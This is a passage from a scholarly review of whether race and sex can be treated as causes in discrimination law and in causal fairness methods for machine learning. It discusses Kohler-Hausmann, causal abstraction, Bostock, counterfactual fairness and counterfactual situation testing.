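Weinberger still thinks the law needs the causal question. In many hiring decisions, an employer may lawfully reject an applicant out of plain dislike. If changing a person's race meant changing everything about them, nobody could distinguish a rejection based on race from one based on dislike.

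### Race as a summary of lower-level traits

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues accept more of Kohler-Hausmann's view in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025). They grant that names, schooling and social relations can be part of what race is, but argue that race can still be a cause. They first made this argument about race, then reworked it around gender in a later version.

Their example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, one can say that it pecks because the object is crimson or because the object is red. Each statement has its own causal model. The first model includes shades such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while the second has only red and blue. A function called an alignment, written τ, links the two models by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

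An alignment alone proves little, since one can be drawn up between any two models. The coarse model counts as an abstraction of the detailed one only if the alignment is causally consistent:

τ(P_low[I]) = P_high[τ(I)]

Here I is an intervention in the detailed model, and P_low[I] is the distribution of that model's variables afterwards. On the right, τ(I) is the corresponding intervention in the coarse model, and P_high[τ(I)] is the resulting distribution. If intervention I changes a crimson object to cyan, an analyst can make that change in the detailed model and then translate the result into coarse terms, or translate the change into "red to blue" and make it in the coarse model. Both routes must give the same pecking behavior. If the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, the two results would differ, and "red" would have no single effect. A relaxed version of the requirement is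 that the two results need only be close.

Race corresponds to the coarse colour. The detailed model contains traits such as name, schooling and dress, and the alignment defines which combinations of these traits make up each race. Any theory of what race is can supply the alignment, provided it can be expressed in such traits. Race then causes worse treatment if changing a person's race by changing some of its constituent traits changes how others treat that person.

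This removes the modularity problem because race and its constituents never appear in the same model. Nobody can turn a red object blue without changing its shade, so a single diagram with an arrow from colour to shade would violate modularity. With colour in one model and shade in another, each model can be modular. The alignment represents the relation between colour and shade, which is constitutive rather than causal. Mossé and colleagues think Kohler-Hausmann and her earlier critics both wrongly assumed that all the relevant variables must be in one model.

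They object that Weinberger's solution gives up too much constructivism. To keep race and names in one diagram, Weinberger has to treat names as signals of race rather than parts of it. The same goes for every other variable in the diagram that might be part of race, such as university, field of work and relations of subordination, which soon leaves nothing for race to consist of. Like Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, they object that using perceived race only moves the problem from race to the perception of race. American discrimination law also refers to race itself.

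The framework gives a good answer to Kohler-Hausmann's example of the man and woman who apply for jobs in identical skirts. In a single diagram, holding dress equal implies that dress is separate from gender, which is odd in an experiment designed around gendered standards of dress. With two models, dress can be part of gender and the experimenter can still hold it equal to compare women in skirts with men in skirts. She can vary gender only by varying traits that are part of it, but she need not vary all of them.

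A drawback of separating the models is that the coarse model leaves out everything that constitutes gender. In the Berkeley admissions case, if applying to certain departments is part of what sex is, an analyst cannot put sex and department in one model and compute the effect of sex with department held fixed. She can hold department fixed in the detailed model, but sex is not a variable there. With this framework, she can still say that sex affects admission, but she cannot divide that effect into direct and indirect parts in the usual way.

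### What an audit study still has to assume

Mossé and colleagues use the framework to state what an audit study would have to establish. Take two résumés that are identical except that one is Andrew's and the other Anne's. Many possible people could have sent each résumé, and most of those behind the first are men and most of those behind the second are women. The study measures the right-hand side of this equation and claims to have learned the left-hand side:

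P[callback | do(man)] − P[callback | do(woman)] = P[callback | do(Andrew's résumé)] − P[callback | do(Anne's résumé)]

The equation holds only if the alignment is causally consistent, or nearly so. A researcher can change the gender that a résumé suggests by changing the name, or by changing the university from Barnard, a women's college, to Columbia, and the two changes may affect callbacks differently. If they do, the researcher needs a rule for combining the effects, and the choice of rule is partly moral. Averaging the effects treats the typical experience as the one that matters. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that the law should look to the experiences of the most marginalised women, and her argument might support a different rule, such as taking the largest effect.

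An auditor also has to assume that the study compares the groups that matter. A résumé that lists an engineering degree, for example, may be typical for a man but unusual for a woman. The auditor can still defend the comparison by arguing that female and male engineers deserve the same opportunities, but that is a moral premise. To conclude that there is no discrimination, the auditor needs the stronger premise that no other comparison matters. Mossé and colleagues do not claim to have defended either assumption. They say that both concern particular causal models and are no reason to abandon causal models of discrimination.

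The campaign-speech experiment that Leavitt reanalysed suggests how causal consistency can fail. Changing the name and stated ethnicity of a candidate who spoke non-native Spanish made no difference to voters' ratings, but also changing the accent to native raised them. Both changes turn an Anglo candidate into a Hispanic one, so a model that represents the candidate only by ethnicity cannot assign the change a single effect.

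According to Mossé and colleagues, Tolbert (2024) draws a cautious conclusion from this kind of variation. Tolbert is agnostic about whether race is a cause, since an intervention on race could be any of many interventions on its constituents, and doubts that the effects of race are uniform enough for racial categories to explain much. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race*, a 2022 conference paper, is more optimistic. It proposes that researchers can use estimates of these effects to begin studying the different mechanisms that produce racial disparities, and that policy can then act on those mechanisms. Varied effects are less of a problem for that purpose, because they may indicate several mechanisms.

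### *Bostock* and social explanation

Kohler-Hausmann and her co-authors made their most concrete case against causal tests in a dispute about sex discrimination. In *Bostock* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination "because of sex", protects gay and transgender workers. At oral argument, the employees' lawyer, Pamela Karlan, described a man and a woman who had each married a man. Their employer fired the man and gave the woman a few days off. Karlan argued that the man lost his job because of his sex, since he would have kept it had he been a woman. The employers answered that a gay man should be compared with a lesbian, whom they would also have fired, so sex made no difference.

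Before the ruling, Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman argued in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us about Sex and Causes* that no neutral fact could settle which comparison was correct. Karlan's comparison keeps attraction to men the same but turns someone who defies expectations about sex into someone who meets them. The employers' comparison keeps the defiance the same but also has to change the partner's sex. According to the paper, each side chose its comparison based on what it already thought employers should be free to do. The paper notes that conservatives tend to resist comparisons that change only a person's sex, because these would classify separate bathrooms as discrimination, but favour comparisons that change only a person's race, because these classify affirmative action as discrimination.

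They proposed replacing the test with what they call social explanation. An employer who fires a man for having a husband does so because the man defies what people expect of men. Those expectations, rather than the man's body, explain the firing. This applies Kohler-Hausmann's earlier claim that "because of" can refer to what makes up a category. A social explanation does not establish that the firing was wrong. They say that requires a moral theory of what employers may do.

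The Court ruled for the employees. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, criticised its reasoning. The majority had treated being gay as a combination of the employee's sex and the partner's sex, then changed the first and kept the second. Justice Alito's dissent showed that a different comparison could give the opposite answer. They contrast this approach with accident law, where a court relies on a theory of duty to define negligence and asks whether the injury would have happened without it. In a discrimination case, a court would similarly decide first whether the employer's action or policy was discriminatory, and then whether the plaintiff would have suffered the harm without it.

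This proposal gives causation a larger role than the 2019 article might suggest. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann say an outcome is discriminatory if its cause is an action or policy that acts on or reinforces harmful social meanings of sex, or the unequal positions that go with sex. They object to treating the plaintiff's sex as the cause and treat the employer's conduct as the cause instead.

Weinberger agrees that Kohler-Hausmann's objection succeeds in this case, because facts about the individual do not determine which comparison to make. Mossé and colleagues can represent the disagreement as one about alignment. A model might give gender four values: conforming man, nonconforming man, conforming woman and nonconforming woman. A man's attraction to men would then help make him a nonconforming man, and firing him while keeping a straight man would be an effect of gender. A model with only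 "man" and "woman" would not necessarily give this result. Their framework makes the choice of model explicit but does not determine which one a court should use.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Mossé and colleagues also replied to the demand for social explanation by treating it as a second causal question, about what would have happened if the norms that make up the category had been different. The first question is whether the employer would have kept the man had he been a woman, given present norms. The second is whether the employer would have kept him in a society that did not expect men to marry women. The later version omits this reply. The reply is plausible, since the norms existed before the firing and influenced it. But Kohler-Hausmann could answer that the norms also make the firing the kind of act it is, a punishment for being the wrong kind of man, and that the second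 question covers only their influence.

Lily Hu has since made the more radical claim that, for categories such as race and sex, what causes what depends partly on moral and political facts. Her argument in *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, which the directory PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, starts from a puzzle about how audit studies can reveal the causal significance of race and sex. In a 2025 article on sex discrimination, she argues that attempts to settle whether sex caused an outcome beg the question.

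Mossé and colleagues accept that moral judgement helps determine which effect a researcher should measure, but they treat the effect itself as an ordinary fact. *Bostock* fits this more modest position. Both comparisons have definite answers. The employer would have kept a woman married to Bill and fired a woman married to a woman, and the two sides could agree on both points. They disagreed about which comparison should matter legally. Hu's stronger claim requires showing that the further question of whether sex caused the firing has its own answer, and that this answer depends on what employers owe their workers.

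## Causal definitions of fairness in machine learning

Researchers on fair machine learning have to build the kind of comparison that the parties disputed in *Bostock* into software that scores thousands of people. A model that predicts success at university learns from data about a society in which race has affected schooling and income, so it can pass on those disadvantages even if race is not among its inputs. In response, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group.

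### An admissions example

Write A for race, X for a person's other recorded features and Ŷ for the prediction. Ŷ[A←a′] is the prediction the person would receive if an analyst set the model's race variable to a′ and let the consequences follow. For a person of race a with features x, counterfactual fairness requires

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every race a′. Both sides concern the same actual person, which is why Kusner and colleagues call this a standard of individual fairness.

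Suppose a university predicts applicants' first-year grades from a test score T. In its causal model, the score depends on race (A is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones) and on U, which stands for everything else that affects the score:

T = 70 + U − 6A

The 6 points represent the loss from attending worse schools. A Black applicant scores 74, so his U is 10. The analyst keeps U at 10, sets A to 0 and gets a score of 80. A prediction based on the raw score would change between the two cases, so it is unfair. A prediction based on U would stay the same, and it would also treat him like a white applicant who actually scored 80. The university needs to know his race to work out his U, so it cannot achieve this kind of fairness by leaving race out of the data.

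Now suppose that race also influences which programme people apply to, and that some programmes give lower grades. Under the original definition, a prediction may not depend on this influence either. Path-specific fairness lets the university exempt it. If the university regards the choice of programme as the applicant's own, it keeps the programme at its actual value and changes only the score. With F for the exempted features and f for their actual values, the requirement becomes

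P(Ŷ[A←a, F←f] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′, F←f] = y | X = x, A = a)

Under a path-specific definition of fairness, only the effects of race along causal paths judged unfair count. Kusner and colleagues give a version of this definition in an appendix and illustrate it with the Berkeley admissions case. They consider it acceptable for sex to affect the choice of department if applicants control that choice.

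They tested the original definition on data about 21,790 American law students. In one of their models, grades and test scores depended on race, sex and an unobserved "knowledge" that was independent of both. Predicting first-year grades from this knowledge alone gave a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a regression that used all the predictors, including race and sex. They acknowledge that no experiment could fully confirm the equations behind such a model. In the university's case, data might support an average gap of 6 points, but could not show that this particular applicant would have gained 6 points by being white.

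### Why the critique applies

Counterfactual fairness avoids one of Kohler-Hausmann's complaints about audit studies, because it lets the test score change along with race instead of holding a person's other features equal. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's modularity argument still applies. If attending worse schools is part of what it is to be Black in America, race is not a separate thing that causes the 6 points. The argument also casts doubt on U, which is supposed to be what remains of an applicant's score after the influence of race is removed.

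Path-specific fairness has the same problem and a second one, since someone must decide which consequences of race are unfair. Mossé and colleagues defend structural causal models partly because definitions of algorithmic fairness rely on them.

Before the critique appeared, Kusner and colleagues had defended treating race as a cause. They described an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. They added that an experiment that varies the names on job applications intervenes on one aspect of race, such as how employers perceive it. This defense has the same problem as Pearl's list of factors for obesity, because causal diagrams usually also show the parts of race as effects of race.

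### Which white counterpart?

Lily Hu examined causal fairness methods in two essays for the online magazine Phenomenal World. In *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), she argued that looking only for a direct effect of race reduces discrimination to irrational decision-making. Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar argument using the example of freckles.

Path-specific methods seem to take more account of what race means in people's lives, because they can remove disadvantages that reach an applicant through school or family income. In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), Hu called them a significant advance but concluded that they do not fully answer Kohler-Hausmann. Her example is Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. His white counterpart might be a Greg with a 3.7 at the same school, a Greg with a 3.9 after adjusting for the racial gap within that school,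 or a Greg with a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby after adjusting for the national gap. Both gaps are real, and in Hu's view the causal facts do not determine which Greg Jamal should be compared with to be treated fairly.

Users of path-specific methods already know part of this difficulty. Whether Greg attends Jamal's school depends on whether they let race affect the choice of school, and they admit that such decisions are moral. The choice between a school-wide and a national gap is harder to handle this way, because it affects the numbers even after everyone agrees on which paths are unfair.

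Hu also argued that the causal analysis may be redundant, because people will pick different paths whenever the results conflict with their moral judgements. She suggested starting instead from the outcomes that a just procedure should produce. For example, people can judge whether it is acceptable for Stuyvesant, an elite public high school in New York, to admit only a handful of Black students without drawing a causal diagram. This approach works better for a whole intake than for an individual. A view about the right racial balance does not settle which of two applicants a school should admit, which is the kind of decision counterfactual fairness was meant for.

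The example of the several Gregs reached statisticians through *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog by a contributor who signs as Jessica. She was generally sympathetic to combining causal models with prediction, but concluded that experts would still have to agree on which paths are fair and which populations to use for the estimates. One reader described an employer who bans afros for everyone. Comparing Black and white employees with the same hair shows no difference in treatment, though the ban burdens Black employees more.

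### What the race variable stands for

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what an analyst changes when changing someone's race. They consider three views of race. If race is biological, the analyst can change a biological trait, but they regard that view as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construct, they think an analyst arguably cannot vary it separately from the injustices that give the concept its purpose. They also reject the suggestion that experiments can vary perceived race instead, because people disagree about what race is and therefore about what someone perceives.

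Their argument moves too quickly from constructivism to the conclusion that race cannot vary. In one constructivist account they cite, Sally Haslanger's, ancestry and appearance mark out racial groups, which allows for those markers to change. They also say that counterfactual fairness holds everything about a person fixed except race, but Kusner and colleagues' definition lets the effects of race change too.

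The paper is more useful as a guide to what modellers should disclose. Kasirzadeh and Smart list questions to answer before using counterfactuals, but do not call for a ban on them. The questions include which theory of race the model assumes, whom its designers consulted about it, and what they lose by turning race into a variable. A university that claimed an applicant named Nora would have been admitted had she not been Latina would have to explain what it means for Nora not to be Latina.

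Hu went further in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (*Journal of Moral Philosophy*, 2024). Algorithms often use factors correlated with race, and Hu asks when a decision based on such a factor is based on race. In the abstract of a 2022 talk with the same title, she argued that approaches based on distinguishing among the causal effects of race "fail to get off the ground" and that a constructivist theory of race answers the question. If neighbourhood is part of what race is, for instance, a lender whose software relies on neighbourhood may be deciding on the basis of race even if the software has no racial data. The theory then has to separate factors that are part of race from those merely correlated with it.

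Reviews of the field describe the dispute but do not settle it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists the manipulability of social categories as an open problem in causal fairness, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) presents Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's constitutive models as one proposed solution. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) instead builds on Greiner and Rubin and recommends that researchers specify what they manipulate and when.

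### Turning the critique into a test

In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) tried to build Kohler-Hausmann's objection into a method for finding discrimination in a classifier's decisions. They call the objection the "Kohler-Hausmann Critique" and sum it up as "fairness given the difference", a phrase she used in a panel discussion at a 2021 workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference.

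Ordinary situation testing starts with a complainant, such as a woman whom a bank has refused a loan. An analyst searches the bank's records for the women (the control group) and the men (the test group) whose finances are most like hers. A higher rejection rate among the women than among the men is evidence of discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri object that this comparison ignores the effect of gender on her finances.

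They keep the control group but choose the test group differently. In their example, the woman has a salary of $35,000 and a bank balance of $7,048. A structural causal model estimates that as a man she would have had a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852. The test group consists of the real men closest to those figures. The analyst then subtracts the test group's rejection rate from the control group's and treats any positive difference as a potential case of discrimination.

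They tried the method on 5,000 invented loan applicants and on the law-student data that Kusner and colleagues used. The table gives the number of cases found, with the share of the protected group in brackets.

| Data and protected group | People in each comparison group | Ordinary situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, women | 15 | 55 (3.2%) | 288 (16.8%) |
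| Loans, women | 100 | 107 (6.3%) | 395 (23.1%) |
| Law school, non-white applicants | 15 | 33 (0.9%) | 256 (7.3%) |
| Law school, non-white applicants | 100 | 64 (1.8%) | 400 (11.4%) |
| Law school, women | 15 | 77 (0.8%) | 78 (0.8%) |
| Law school, women | 100 | 258 (2.7%) | 296 (3.1%) |

The new method also found cases of discrimination among people whom the classifier had treated in a counterfactually fair way. For example, a bank might reject both a woman and her male counterpart but accept most men who resemble him.

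Finding more cases does not make the method more accurate. Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote the financial penalty for women into the loan data and invented the law school's admission rule, with a cutoff based on the median grades and test scores at a top law school. Neither the loan rule nor the admission rule uses race or gender, so the additional cases come from the causal model's estimates of how race or gender changed people's finances or scores. The results for women in the law-school data fit this explanation. Kusner and colleagues had found only a very weak link between sex and scores in these data, so a woman's male counterpart would look much like her. With 15 people in each group, the two methods found almost the same number of cases. The counts also include differences too small to be statistically significant.

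The method answers a weaker objection than Kohler-Hausmann's. It accounts for gender's effect on a woman's salary, and it resembles the ideal experiment that Kohler-Hausmann said a defender of the counterfactual model would need, which removes average differences produced by racial institutions. But it still models gender as a separate variable, with no causes of its own and with salary among its effects. Alvarez and Ruggieri say that critics of counterfactuals overlook how a good causal model can adjust a person's other features. This is a fair reply to Kasirzadeh and Smart, who had described those features as fixed, but it does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object to representing parts of a social category as its effects.

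A thin constructivist could accept the method as it stands. A thick constructivist might still use its comparison groups, reading the equations as a description of how men's and women's finances differ. They would then need a moral argument for comparing this woman with richer men. Alvarez and Ruggieri allow for such an argument, since they expect experts and other interested parties to agree on a view of the society before anyone runs the test.

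### Keeping the causal criteria

Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024) develops a general framework for tracing disparities to the mechanisms that produce them. It connects the framework to American law by placing disparate treatment and disparate impact at two ends of a spectrum. The first bars the protected attribute from having a direct effect on a decision, and the second bars any effect at all. Between the two, an employer or university may use some features that race or sex has influenced if it has a legitimate need for them.

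The framework depends on separating direct from indirect effects, which Kohler-Hausmann thinks is impossible when the supposedly neutral features are part of race. Plečko and Bareinboim introduce the framework with the Berkeley case, drawing gender and department as separate variables connected by an arrow. They suggest that society may be to blame for steering women away from certain departments even if the university did not discriminate. This is a moral position about responsibility and does not address whether the arrow should be there.

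Ricardo Silva, one of the creators of counterfactual fairness, dismisses a constructivist objection as an "old favorite zombie" in a footnote to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). In his summary, race has many constitutive aspects, it is not obvious that one intervention could control them all, and therefore no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause. He declines to discuss the objection further and cites neither Kohler-Hausmann nor Hu. His summary misses their point that a model cannot separate race from its own parts, a position that can accept that an employer's reaction to a name has a cause.

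Both sides of Silva's main dispute with Plečko and Bareinboim take the variables for granted. In Plečko and Bareinboim's example, one gender performs better at work, but the employer pays the other gender a bonus that exactly cancels the difference. Pay then appears counterfactually fair, although the employer is rewarding gender directly. Silva replies that counterfactual fairness was meant for making predictions, not for judging existing salaries, and that a path-specific version can allow for differences in performance.

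That reply suggests a better answer to Kohler-Hausmann than the footnote does. Her critique concerns what discrimination is and how to detect it, whereas Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a way to choose which information a predictor may use, after someone has judged what is fair. The university in the admissions example could defend adding 6 points to Black applicants' scores on moral grounds, to make up for worse schools. But it would then not need to claim that a particular applicant would have scored 80 had he been white, and without that claim the adjustment is no longer counterfactual.
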